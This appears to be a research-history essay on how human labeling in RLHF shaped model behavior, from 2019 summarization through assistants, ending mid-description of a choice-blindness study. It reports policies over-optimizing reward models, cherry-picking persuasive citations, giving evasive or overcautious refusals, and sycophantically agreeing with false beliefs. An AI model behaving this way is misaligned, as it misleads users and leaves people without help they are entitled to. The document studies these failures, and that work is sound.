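The experts preferred the copy on every measure. Fabbri and colleagues looked into why and found that many references contained links or teasers for other articles, which the experts treated as made-up content. Others were bullet points joined into a paragraph, so they did not read as connected prose. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) still named the quality of the references as an obstacle to comparing summarizers on the main news datasets.

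The openings of the articles are unusually good summaries. Many *Daily Mail* articles in the dataset have "scroll down for video" as their fourth sentence. *Facet-Aware Evaluation for Extractive Summarization* (2019) reports that in these articles, the first three sentences are often enough to summarize the whole article, and similar sentences often appear again later. Those three sentences may not be part of the article's body. A person could reasonably prefer them to a series of disconnected highlights without taking a shortcut. In OpenAI's later work, published by Stiennon and colleagues in 2020, trained labelers again preferred lead-3 to the news reference summaries, and the researchers generally agreed with them after checking a sample.

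In *SummEval*, Fabbri and colleagues also gave the same summaries and instructions to experts and to crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and the correlation between the two groups' scores was close to zero. The crowd workers tended to give a summary similar scores for all four qualities, even when it had an obvious fault in just one. These workers didn't label for Ziegler and colleagues, but their scores show that labelers can provide the ratings they're asked for while judging something other than what the instructions describe.

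The shortcut explanation is most needed for the Reddit results. Reddit posts often start with background and reach their point late, so their first three sentences aren't especially likely to make a good summary. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues found that simple copying rules did poorly on Reddit posts, yet the 2019 labelers preferred lead-3 to the posters' own summaries 97% of the time. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Stiennon and colleagues filtered the posts for quality and kept only those with references of 24 to 48 tokens. The 2019 references were rougher. The musician's fan, for example, had summed up several paragraphs as "Emma music gud yes very love magic". Length may also have mattered, since the 2019 researchers made sure that the model summaries they showed labelers had at least 55 tokens, while the fan's summary has seven words.

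On the news dataset, accurate copying and poor references can explain most of what happened, even if every labeler was careful. On Reddit, hurried labeling plausibly contributed, though poor references may also have played a part. The 2019 experiment did not include a direct test, which would have asked labelers to choose between a copied passage and an accurate, well-written paraphrase of the same length, and then asked the researchers to do the same.

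### Checking labels while training runs

Ziegler and colleagues thought poor labels were holding their summarizers back, and that collecting labels live had lowered their quality. Labelers typically returned a judgment on a summary in about 30 minutes, and Scale AI had to change its usual quality checks to work that quickly.

A few trusted labelers learned the task and judged a large set of the starting model's outputs. Comparisons on which several of them agreed became test questions. Scale checked its freelancers by mixing these questions into their real work, and removed those who did badly.

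This system became weaker during training because its test questions kept using summaries from the starting model. They looked like real work at first, but a freelancer could tell the two apart once the policy had changed. The tests were also unlikely to catch a labeler who simply chose copies, because a copied summary was often the only accurate one from the starting model, and a careful labeler would tend to choose it too.

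Labelers' work had been even harder to check in an earlier version of the task, which asked them to score each output from 1 to 10. Two good labelers could use the scale differently, and scores bunched around 7 and 8, so a careless worker could escape notice by giving every output one of those scores. Scores also drifted during training as labelers got used to the policy's newer outputs, much as the people who rated virtual dogs changed their standards with the dog's behavior. Choosing the best of four outputs avoids the drift but forces labelers to compare different kinds of faults, such as a missing point and a clumsy sentence. The researchers suggested asking people to describe what was wrong with a summary or to correct it. Two people who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that both faults are real.

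Ziegler and colleagues also trained a policy without live labels, using 60,000 labels of only the starting model's outputs. Labelers preferred the live-label policy's summaries on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, but its results table gives 64%.) The researchers also noticed that the policy without live labels often wrote inaccurate summaries.

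They were right to be cautious about this comparison, because they had only one training run of each kind. In a footnote on the ROUGE scores, they say the gap between live and fixed labels could be "largely noise". In their other results, on Reddit, the policy with 60,000 labels won only 40% of the time against one with 30,000, and on news, the policy with 60,000 lost narrowly to one with 15,000. Sampling error is too small to explain the Reddit result. Either more labels made the policy worse or, more likely, runs differed by about as much as the apparent benefit of live labels.

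Later experiments support the general idea that fresh labels help. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), a study from Google DeepMind, found that training on the current policy's outputs had a clear advantage over training on fixed data, and that differences in the fixed data's coverage and quality could not convincingly explain it. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran four rounds of labeling and retraining, usually repeating each method eight times. They saw less over-optimization, in which a policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while its real quality falls, with each round, though some remained after the fourth. They got the best results by training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds, as Ziegler and colleagues had done. Even so, Lambert describes the need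 for labels on the current model's outputs as "not well documented", although developers commonly collect them.

Wolf and colleagues, like Asghari and colleagues, used a large reward model in place of human labelers in their experiments. Time pressure does not affect such a model's labels, and its standard stays the same throughout. These studies can show that a reward model becomes outdated without new labels, but they leave out the problem that mattered most in 2019, the loss of control over how people were labeling.

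The policy trained without live labels doesn't show whether that loss of control caused the copying, because the researchers had collected its labels under the same demand for speed. They recommended collecting labels in batches partly to relax that demand.

### A reward with the wrong sign

One training run on the happy-mood task failed because of a bug the researchers introduced while reorganizing their code. The bug reversed the sign of the reward, which alone would usually have produced gibberish, but it also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The policy therefore stayed close to natural language while being optimized for the outputs that labelers liked least.

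Labelers had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative and never to choose it, however cheerful it was. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, regardless of the passage it was continuing. The labelers followed their instructions, but a bug in the code turned every rejection into a reward, so the labels they gave during training could not fix the problem. The researchers were asleep and discovered the bug only after training had finished. They proposed giving any labeler the power to halt a training run, just as workers in Toyota's factories can pull a cord to stop the production line.

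## 2020 to 2022: summarization with trained labelers and batched labels

In OpenAI's 2019 summarization runs, which collected labels live, policies learned to copy from the source. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in batches instead, which gave them time to train the labelers and check their work. The new policies copied far fewer whole sentences, but their summaries grew as long as the rules allowed.

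### How the labelers worked

In a blog post about the project, OpenAI reports hiring about 80 contractors and paying them by the hour rather than per summary. New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the people who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later fired the lowest performers. Labelers could ask questions in a chat room, during office hours or on video calls. Each labeler also got 10 to 20% of their questions from a shared pool, so the researchers could see who disagreed with whom.

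The labeling task also changed. Before seeing the post, labelers wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed if they had read the post first. Then they compared two summaries, using a nine-point scale to show how confident they were that one was better. The instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose as the post, concision and style. The 2019 Reddit instructions had named only one fault, information that wasn't in the text.

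The researchers trained four generations of reward model, each on all the labels collected so far. The first used about 11,000 comparisons and the last about 65,000. Roughly 23% of the comparisons in the final set included a summary by a policy trained with reinforcement learning, but none of those summaries came from the two final policies, which people judged only in evaluations. To check whether the labelers' standards were drifting, the researchers included comparisons between a supervised model's summaries and the reference summaries in most batches. The labelers' preference between the two stayed about the same.

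### Agreement between labelers and researchers

Labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with one another on 73%, with standard errors of 2 and 4 points. These figures look much better than those from 2019, but labelers chose between two summaries in 2020 and among four in 2019.

| Reddit summaries | Agreement by chance | Two researchers | A researcher and a labeler |
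|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, four options | 25% | 61% | 38% |
| 2020, two options | 50% | 73% | 77% |

A rough way to compare them is to ask how far each figure gets from chance toward perfect agreement:

(agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

On this scale, agreement between researchers hardly changed, from 0.48 in 2019 to 0.46 in 2020, while agreement between researchers and labelers rose from 0.17 to 0.54. The main text of Ziegler and colleagues gives researcher-labeler agreement in 2019 as 46% instead of 38%, which would make the 2019 figure 0.28 instead of 0.17. The 2020 figures leave out comparisons in which either person had no preference, which probably raises them a little.

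The labelers came to judge summaries much as the researchers did, partly because the researchers dismissed people who disagreed with them too often. Stiennon and colleagues define a good summary by their own judgment, so the labelers they trained and selected may well have shared any blind spots the researchers had.

The 77% also comes from summaries by a small supervised model. Over the whole training set, the figure was about 73%, and it fell to about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries by the same trained policy. On summaries by the larger final policy, two labelers agreed with each other only 60% of the time (±6 points). Choosing between two good summaries is presumably harder than choosing between a good one and a bad one.

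### How much to credit the labeling

The final policies had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Labelers preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. They preferred the larger policy's summaries 70% of the time.

Better labeling may have contributed a lot to this, but the researchers had also changed the instructions, the starting model, the model size, the length limit, the selection of posts and part of the learning algorithm. Nobody trained the new models on labels collected the old way, or the old model on the new labels.

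The drop in copying is especially hard to attribute to the labelers. In 2019, with the same labelers, starting from a supervised model instead of plain GPT-2 had already cut the share of copied sentences on Reddit from 71% to 6%. The 2020 policies all started from a supervised model, so they would probably have copied few whole sentences however well the labelers worked.

Stiennon and colleagues used a finer measure of copying, the share of adjacent word pairs in a summary that also appear in the same order in the source. It detects copied phrases as well as whole sentences, so the results aren't comparable with the 2019 percentages.

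| Word pairs found in the source | Reddit, 1.3B | Reddit, 6.7B | News, 1.3B | News, 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| language model before any summary training | 67% | 61% | 76% | 76% |
| after supervised training on Reddit summaries | 49% | 49% | 60% | 57% |
| after further training on human labels | 53% | 46% | 65% | 51% |

Training on human labels increased copying in the smaller model and reduced it in the larger one, on both datasets. This could be chance, since there is only one final policy of each size. Or the larger model may have been able to paraphrase without introducing mistakes, so a labeler who cared about accuracy no longer had to choose the copy. That would fit the simpler explanation of the 2019 results, that copying was the easiest way for a weak model to be accurate.

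Two other results suggest that the reward model's accuracy depended on more than label quality. Leaving out the labelers who agreed least with the researchers did not make the reward model more accurate, although these labelers had already passed the screening. Doubling the size of the reward model improved its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points from doubling the number of labels.

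### Lead-3 with different labelers

Lead-3, the first three sentences of the text, is useful for comparing the two groups of labelers because it doesn't depend on any model. The 2019 labelers preferred it to the reference summaries on 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. If they did so only because they were rushed, labelers with more time and closer supervision should have preferred the references on both datasets.

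On news articles, the 2020 labelers rated lead-3 (the article's first three sentences) above the reference summaries, with average scores of 6.23 and 5.54 out of 7. Most of that gap comes from length, since lead-3 averaged 475 characters and the references 314. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that lead-3 gained 0.34 points per extra 100 characters, so at 314 characters it would score about 6.23 − 1.61 × 0.34 = 5.68, still slightly above the references.

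The researchers wondered whether the labelers had made a mistake, but concluded that their judgments were reasonable. In a sample of 143 comparisons, labelers rated lead-3 at least three points higher in 20, and rated the reference higher by a similar margin in only 7. Of the 20 lower-rated references, 13 left out a key point, often one that a reader would have known from the headline, and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. One published example concerns a Dutch company that hired pole-dancing robots for an event in London. The reference, which scored 3 to lead-3's 7, describes what the robots are made of and who created them, but doesn't mention the company or the event.

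On Reddit, by contrast, simple copying rules did poorly. The published ratings cover three posts, with summaries that copy the first two sentences rather than the first three. Labelers gave all three copies 7 out of 7 for accuracy, but 4, 1 and 1 for coverage and 3, 1 and 2 overall, while the posters' own summaries scored 6, 6 and 7 overall. One post was about a boyfriend who neglected his studies for a video game, but its first two sentences only greet Reddit and say that the relationship has been great.

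The first two sentences are easier to beat than the first three, and the 2020 researchers had also removed the shortest and longest references. The 2020 reward model, which learned from the trained labelers' choices, gives a rough idea of how much these differences matter. The larger version scored the reference above the first two sentences 74% of the time, but above the first three (lead-3) only 56% of the time. The references that the researchers had removed scored a little over 0.5 units lower on average, which multiplies lead-3's odds of beating them by about 1.6. Lead-3 would therefore win about 56% of the time against those references, compared with 44% against the ones the researchers kept.

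That is still far below 97%. The estimate uses a reward model instead of people, and an average can hide some very bad references. Still, the estimate suggests that the 2019 labelers applied a different standard to Reddit posts.

The case that the 2019 labelers were merely taking shortcuts is therefore weaker. Their preference for lead-3 on news doesn't show that they were careless, because careful labelers shared it and the researchers mostly agreed. On Reddit, haste is still a plausible explanation, but so are the old instructions, which emphasized accuracy.

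Stiennon and colleagues also checked how often people chose the summary that copied more, and how often they chose the longer one. Both summaries in each pair came from the same model, so differences between models could not affect the result.

| Summaries by | Labelers chose more copied | Labelers chose longer | Reward model favored more copied | Reward model favored longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
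| supervised 1.3B, Reddit | 58% | 54% | 56% | 54% |
| supervised 6.7B, Reddit | 56% | 57% | 58% | 60% |
| final 6.7B policy, Reddit | 53% | 56% | 53% | 60% |
| supervised 6.7B, news | 50% | 62% | 52% | 65% |

Trained labelers slightly preferred summaries with more copying on Reddit and had no such preference on news. The researchers also chose the summary with more copying 62% of the time on the first set of pairs (standard error 4 points), so a mild preference for copying is not a sign of laziness.

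The larger policy copied slightly less, although a 56% or 58% win rate could have made copying much more common if every copied phrase had earned the same bonus. Perhaps copying helped mainly when the other summary contained an error, and so mattered less as the policy made fewer errors.

### Summaries that grew to the limit

The researchers capped summaries at 48 tokens. OpenAI says that labelers tended to prefer longer summaries and that the policies "converged to the longest allowable length". The instructions listed concision as a desired quality, but ranked it fifth of six.

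To estimate how much of the policies' success came from length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a formula to the labelers' choices:

P(A beats B) = σ( q_A − q_B + c · log(length of A / length of B) )

Here q_A and q_B measure the quality of the models that wrote the two summaries, and c measures the effect of length. When the lengths are equal, the last term is zero, and the remaining terms estimate how often A would win. This correction lowered the larger policy's win rate against the posters' own summaries from 70% to 65%. Length also accounted for about a third of the policy's advantage over the supervised model of the same size.

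The length correction removes some of what made the longer summaries better. A 48-token summary can include an important fact that a 30-token one has to leave out, and a careful reader may prefer it for that reason. The researchers chose the longer of the 1.3B model's summaries 56% of the time, about as often as the labelers did. The formula also assumes that length has the same effect whichever model wrote the summary.

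Some of the bias came from the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve existing summaries with small edits, then had other labelers compare each edited summary with the original in a blind test. When the edit shortened the summary, labelers preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. (The paper's appendix gives 76.2% and 66.0%.) When the edit lengthened the summary, labelers preferred the edited version 88.6% of the time and the reward model scored it higher 89.2% of the time.

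The labelers did like longer summaries, then, but the reward model exaggerated their preference.

The same length bias later appeared in assistants and has been hard to remove. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that two methods that weakened the link between length and reward also made reward models worse at predicting people's choices overall. On prompts where people preferred the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled.

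### Optimizing too far

The researchers also measured over-optimization. They trained several policies against an earlier reward model, fitted to about 47,000 comparisons, and varied the coefficient β of the KL penalty. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries.

As the policy moved away from its starting point, people at first liked its summaries more. Their preference then levelled off and fell, while the reward model kept predicting further gains. OpenAI reports that the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the human-written reference summaries, so the reward model had been trained on few references that scored any higher.

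The most extreme policy had a KL divergence of about 250 nats from the starting model. For a 48-token summary, that is about 5 nats per token, so on average the policy gave each token it wrote roughly 180 times the probability that the starting model gave it. The larger final policy had a divergence of 14 nats, which is a factor of about 1.3 per token.

In one Reddit post, a 28-year-old man asked whether he was too old to take up gymnastics. The extreme policy's summary began, "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", and ended with a profane plea to change "this policy". Its summary of a post about a broken fridge used much the same wording, with a landlord who "stubbornly postponees" the repair. The summaries kept the rough gist of each post, but few people would want to read them.

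The pleas for help may have grown out of a milder error, a preference in the reward models for summaries that ask for advice. More than half the posts in the dataset came from a relationship forum, where many posters asked for advice. Stiennon and colleagues tested their final reward models on posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't usually want advice. Adding "What should I do?" to the reference summary raised its score about 66% of the time with the smaller reward model, but only about 25% with the larger one. However, the larger model rewarded repetition more often. In 42% of cases, it scored a post's title higher when the title appeared twice in a row, compared with 15% for the smaller model.

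The labelers rejected these summaries, so the fault was in the reward model rather than in what people approved. The last batches of labels included more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries by two less extreme policies trained on the same reward model. These comparisons gave the next reward model examples of what that training produced.

Measuring the curve precisely takes a great many labels, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold-standard" reward model instead of people to provide them. The researchers trained a second reward model on these labels and optimized against it. Over-optimization occurred both with reinforcement learning and with picking the best of many outputs.

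According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score typically rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then declines. The 2022 study did not find an equally clear rule for how the curve depends on the number of labels. Because these experiments don't use human labelers, they can't detect behavior that people wrongly approve of.

### Summarizing books in parts

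A labeler can read a Reddit post in a minute or two, but labelers needed over 12 hours on average to read a whole book and another hour to summarize it. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) made the job manageable by dividing it into shorter summarization tasks. A program split each book into passages of about 600 tokens. The policy, a version of GPT-3, summarized each passage, then summarized groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the entire book. An average book had about 200 passages, and combining their summaries usually took three rounds.

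Labelers, many of them from the 2020 project, wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the policy's outputs at each level. They judged a summary only against the text the policy had been given, which at the higher levels was a set of other summaries, so they didn't need to have read the book.

Wu and colleagues also told labelers to judge each summary relative to its length. If one summary had 100 tokens and another had 200, the labeler had to decide which made better use of its length. With this instruction, length had no significant effect on the ratings. The researchers still set a hard limit on length, so this result doesn't show what the policy would have done without one.

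They also compared collecting labelers' choices with having the same people write more good summaries, which had been too expensive to test in 2020. On short passages, a 6-billion-parameter policy trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons clearly outperformed a model trained on 20,000 written summaries. Comparisons were also about three times as fast to collect as written summaries.

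For the final test, two labelers read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, too recently for the model to have seen them in training. The labelers wrote summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but its average score was well below that of the human summaries.

Ratings for entire books were also much lower than ratings at any single level. Mistakes built up as the policy summarized its own summaries, and labelers at higher levels couldn't see them. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the policy had only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Even a careful labeler with the same passage could reasonably approve that summary, because the passage alone doesn't show that it is wrong.

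Labelers who had read the books found other problems. The policy often confused characters, and many summaries read like lists of events. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. When summarizing a prequel to *The Hunger Games*, the policy added characters who appear only in the original trilogy.

Training on every level of the process didn't fix this. The last large model trained that way was noticeably worse than the one before it. Poor labels at the higher levels may be part of the reason, since labelers agreed with one another less when working from incoherent summaries, but the researchers couldn't rule out a bug or bad luck. When they continued training from an earlier policy, the new one developed a tendency to begin summaries with a character's name and the word "reflects". After that, they restarted each round from a supervised model.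 They don't report whether labelers liked the phrase.

### Critiques that help people find flaws

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, let people see the entire source and helped them check answers against it. They trained a model to answer questions about a passage, for example by summarizing a story's setting, and to write critiques, which are short comments that point out a flaw in an answer.

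The experiment used three kinds of answers: answers by the model, honest answers by people, and answers in which people had planted a hard-to-spot flaw. For each kind, one person looked for flaws unaided and another saw eight critiques by the model, which they could use, edit or ignore. A different person worked in each of the six conditions, and all of them came from the pool of labelers who had supplied the model's training data.

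| | Without the model's critiques | With them |
|---|---|---|
| model answers in which people found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| average rating of model answers, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| planted flaws that people found | 27% | 45% |
| critiques judged valid, on answers with planted flaws | 73% | 71% |

People found nothing wrong with 46% of the model's answers without help and 22% with help. With help, they also found about 50% more flaws in total and spent little extra time, although neither condition had a time limit. Much of their approval without help had apparently depended on not noticing flaws.

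The critiques may instead have led people to object to good answers. Many of the extra flaws were minor, and some were nitpicks. The planted flaws are the best evidence against this explanation, because the people who wrote them knew what was wrong. These writers also judged the other critiques of their answers, and they found nearly the same share valid whether or not the critics had help. But even with help, people missed 55% of the planted flaws, and those flaws were invented by people, not learned by a policy from its labelers.

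The model's critiques were also less helpful than those written by people, and they left out some problems the model could detect, so a labeler who relied on them would not learn of those problems. Saunders and colleagues had the model write two answers and chose between them in two ways. The first used the model's own estimate of which answer was more likely to be flawed. The second used the critiques, with a person judging how serious each criticism was. For summaries, the model's estimate led to better choices, and the gap did not shrink in larger models.

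The researchers did not train a policy on labels from people who had this help. Their critique model learned only by imitating human examples. If developers rewarded critiques that people found convincing, they would be training on human approval again. Saunders and colleagues warn that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a sound critique of a bad one.

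## Assistants trained on rounds of human comparisons, from 2021

Labelers can check a summary against its source text, but an assistant answers questions about almost anything, so its labelers must often rely on their own knowledge. From 2021, developers trained assistants on tens of thousands of such comparisons. Researchers traced several habits to these comparisons, including citing persuasive sources, refusing evasively, writing at length, and agreeing with the user in a confident tone.

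### Convincing citations

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions using a simple text browser, starting with about 6,000 examples of people doing the same. The model could search the web, follow links and quote passages. It then wrote an answer that cited those passages, which gave labelers sources to check. Most of the questions came from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

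Labelers compared about 21,500 pairs of answers and spent around ten minutes on each pair. They could rate how trustworthy the sources were and mark how well each claim was supported. A claim counted as supported if it was common knowledge or a reliable reference backed it. The researchers didn't ask labelers to investigate the facts, which the researchers thought would be difficult and subjective. The researchers agreed with the labelers 74% of the time, close to the 77% agreement in the 2020 summarization project.

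Labelers saw the passages the model had quoted but not the pages it had passed over, so an answer with one-sided sources could look as well supported as a fair one. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure rewards models for cherry-picking references that labelers will find convincing.

Their main model used best-of-N sampling instead of reinforcement learning. It attempted each question 64 times, and a reward model selected the highest-scoring answer. Different attempts could visit different pages, so the reward model was selecting sources as well as wording. Labelers preferred the selected answers to answers the same model gave without this selection 68% of the time.

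Nobody measured whether the selected answers relied on one-sided sources. The researchers point to an early sign of the problem, which is that the model usually accepted the assumptions in a question. They tested this with 20 conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, writing a skeptical, a neutral and a credulous question about each. A credulous question might ask why the government faked the moon landing. Credulous questions seemed to produce inaccurate answers more often, but the sample was too small for a firm conclusion, and a question's slant had no clear effect on whether the answer endorsed the false belief. All the models tested used a reward model to select answers, so there was no model trained only on the human examples for comparison, and the test can't show that the labels caused the problem.

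In another evaluation, the researchers removed the citations and hired new contractors. They gave them brief instructions on what to look for and told them to check doubtful claims with a search engine. These evaluators preferred the model's answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, so citations were not the only reason people preferred the model's answers. The result is little evidence of whether the sources were fair.

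*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that labelers for Anthropic's early assistant often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work, although their instructions said that "lying isn't helpful". The paper gives no count and doesn't report whether the trained policy produced more of these addresses.

### Evasive refusals

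Anthropic's labelers chatted with the model and chose between two replies at each turn. Some asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful reply. Others red-teamed the model, trying to provoke harmful behavior, and picked the *more harmful* reply. In the red-teaming comparisons, the reward model learned to favor the reply the labelers had not picked.

A flat refusal such as "I can't answer that" is rarely the more harmful of two replies, so this procedure tends to reward it. Many early policies became too cautious and recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. One such policy's scores on red-team prompts had reached the top of the range found in the training data, but its helpfulness scores had not. The researchers concluded that they had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

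The researchers would have preferred a model that explained what was wrong with a request and perhaps talked the user out of it. The model had little chance to learn this from the labels. Because red-teamers kept choosing the worse reply, their conversations drifted toward harm, and the data contained little guidance on what a good reply would look like after the first turn.

Fresh labels didn't fill this gap, because the weekly rounds covered only the other task:

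| Replies came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| the assistant before RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| the same assistant, with a reward model picking the best of several replies | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF policies, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

In the weekly rounds, labelers could still vote against a needless refusal of an ordinary request. But they never compared replies that the new policies gave to harmful requests, so the reward model depended on old labels for those.

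The KL penalty did little to restrain these policies. Its coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward. When two replies differ by 0.1, the higher-scoring one is expected to win only 52.5% of comparisons. How far a behavior spread therefore depended mostly on how long training ran.

Later in 2022, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) attributed the evasiveness to crowdworkers having rewarded it, probably because their instructions asked only which reply was more harmless. Evasive replies also do well when red-teamers are asked to choose the more harmful reply, and a footnote adds that this instruction may also have been responsible.

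When the researchers tested the older kind of policy again, they told evaluators to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The policy's harmlessness ratings now fell in the later stages of training, and its lead over a policy trained only to be helpful was much smaller than in the earlier paper. This suggests that people had approved of evasive replies because of the question they were asked. But the evaluators also came from a different company, and the underlying models had improved. The researchers did not collect the training labels again under the new instructions and train another policy on them, which would have tested the explanation directly.

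Instead, they had an AI model choose the less harmful reply according to written principles. The resulting policy was almost never evasive. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the policy also started from a model fine-tuned on replies that were rarely evasive. When they trained the policy for too long, it began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to red-team prompts. People had not judged any replies for harmlessness in this training, so the fault lay in the automated substitute for human judgments.

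### Length

The preference for longer summaries also has a parallel in assistants. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained small reward models on 160,800 of Anthropic's public comparisons. In one with 86 million parameters, the correlation between a reply's length and its score was 0.16. This is weak, since length would account for less than 3% of the variation in scores. The correlation also mixes replies to different prompts, whereas training a policy depends on differences between replies to the same prompt. Wu sees the result as confirming the length bias that Singhal and colleagues studied in *A Long Way to Go* (2024).

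Wu then swapped the winner and loser in a random share of the training pairs. The correlation with length rose to 0.22 when 10% of the labels were wrong and to 0.29 at 30%. At 50% the labels contained no information, yet the reward model still tended to rank longer replies higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39. (The ordinary correlation was 0.15 at that point, so the 0.39 should not be compared with the earlier figures.)

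A ranking learned from random labels can't reflect labelers' preferences, so some of the length bias may come from the reward model itself, as it did with the 2020 summaries. Wu did not train a policy on these scores, so the experiment doesn't show how much longer an assistant's replies would become.

### Agreement and a confident tone

Sharma and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024), examined whether people prefer replies that agree with the user. According to Shapira and colleagues, the study found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

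Shapira and colleagues compared a public model before and after reinforcement learning and found that the later version agreed with users' false beliefs more often. The comparison covers one pair of models and doesn't trace the change to particular labels. They describe the earlier evidence that RLHF increases agreement as mostly observational too.

The evidence on confident tone comes mainly from a reward model. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's researchers tested their reward model on pairs of replies they had written themselves. It chose the better reply 86% of the time but was confidently wrong on three pairs, each time preferring a polished, misleading reply to one that admitted ignorance. In the worst case, a question about US presidential elections, it strongly preferred an answer that put the total number of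 electors at 270. The real total is 538, and 270 is the number needed to win.

The reward model had learned only from replies written by models, so these human-written ones may have been unfamiliar to it. The test doesn't show what the labelers would have chosen. The researchers did not expect the labelers to check facts much, though, and warn that labelers will stop penalizing errors once the errors become subtle enough. On the other hand, RLHF improved the larger models' scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

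Agreement and confidence are hard to separate. Shapira and colleagues compared reward-model scores for replies that agreed with the user and replies that corrected them. They generated the agreeing replies with an instruction not to admit that the user might be wrong, so the reward models may have been responding partly to the more assured style. The researchers acknowledge this, and they did not control for length either.

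### When a bias in comparisons grows

The main result in Shapira and colleagues makes it possible to calculate whether training will increase agreement with a false belief. For a given prompt, let p be the share of the starting model's replies that agree with the user. Let M₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over those replies, and M₀ the average over replies that correct the user. At the optimum, the share that agree is:

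new share = p·M₁ / ( p·M₁ + (1 − p)·M₀ )

Training multiplies the odds of agreement by M₁/M₀, so agreement grows exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀.

In an invented example, the starting model agrees 20% of the time and every agreeing reply scores 1. In one version, all corrections are blunt and score 0, so labelers prefer agreement 73% of the time. In the other, one correction in ten is tactful and scores 3. Labelers prefer a tactful correction to agreement 88% of the time, but they still prefer agreement in 67% of comparisons overall.

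| β | Agreement, if all corrections are blunt | Agreement, if one correction in ten is tactful |
|---|---|---|
| starting model | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 22% | 21% |
| 2 | 29% | 23% |
| 1 | 40% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 4% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

A few excellent corrections reverse the outcome, even though labelers still prefer agreement in most comparisons. Anthropic's red-team data lacked such alternatives to evasive replies. If the model hardly ever writes a thoughtful refusal, or labelers never get to choose one, training can't favor it over an evasive reply.

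Shapira and colleagues also show that when the Bradley-Terry model fits people's choices exactly, the average gap in score between agreeing and correcting replies equals the average log-odds that labelers choose the agreeing one. With tactful corrections, this average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7. The positive value fits the growth in agreement in the table down to β = 2.

If the fit is imperfect, the actual gap could be smaller. Suppose all the real and predicted choice probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are off by 5 percentage points on average. The gap could then fall short of the log-odds by as much as 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.56. In the example, the gap would still be at least 0.14. With an average error of 7 points, there might be no gap at all.

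They add that this effect barely affects a starting model that is confident in its own knowledge and almost never agrees with a false belief. This holds only while M₁/M₀ remains modest.

As a remedy, they propose subtracting a penalty of β log(M₁/M₀) from the score of agreeing replies whenever M₁ exceeds M₀. This keeps agreement at its starting level while changing the trained policy as little as possible. With only blunt corrections, the penalty is 1 at every β, which cancels the agreeing replies' advantage. The researchers proved this result but did not train a policy with the penalty. Using it requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

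They also conjecture that agreement will be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt judges the replies, because someone with a mistaken belief may choose the reply that repeats it. Anthropic's labelers wrote their own messages and then chose between the answers. Nobody has yet compared them with independent labelers on the same prompts.

### Choices swapped without notice

All these calculations treat a label as evidence of a preference the labeler really has. Wu tested this assumption with a method from psychology. In *choice blindness* experiments, researchers secretly replace the option someone chose and see whether the person notices. In a well-known version with photographs of faces, people missed 87% of the swaps.

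Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online research platform, and showed each of them 20 pairs of replies from Anthropic's dataset. Participants saw the two replies side by side and picked the better one. On some trials, the next page showed the chosen reply and asked for a written justification. On four trials per person, it showed the other reply instead, under a heading that said the participant had selected it. The page did not label the reply A or B or show the two replies together.

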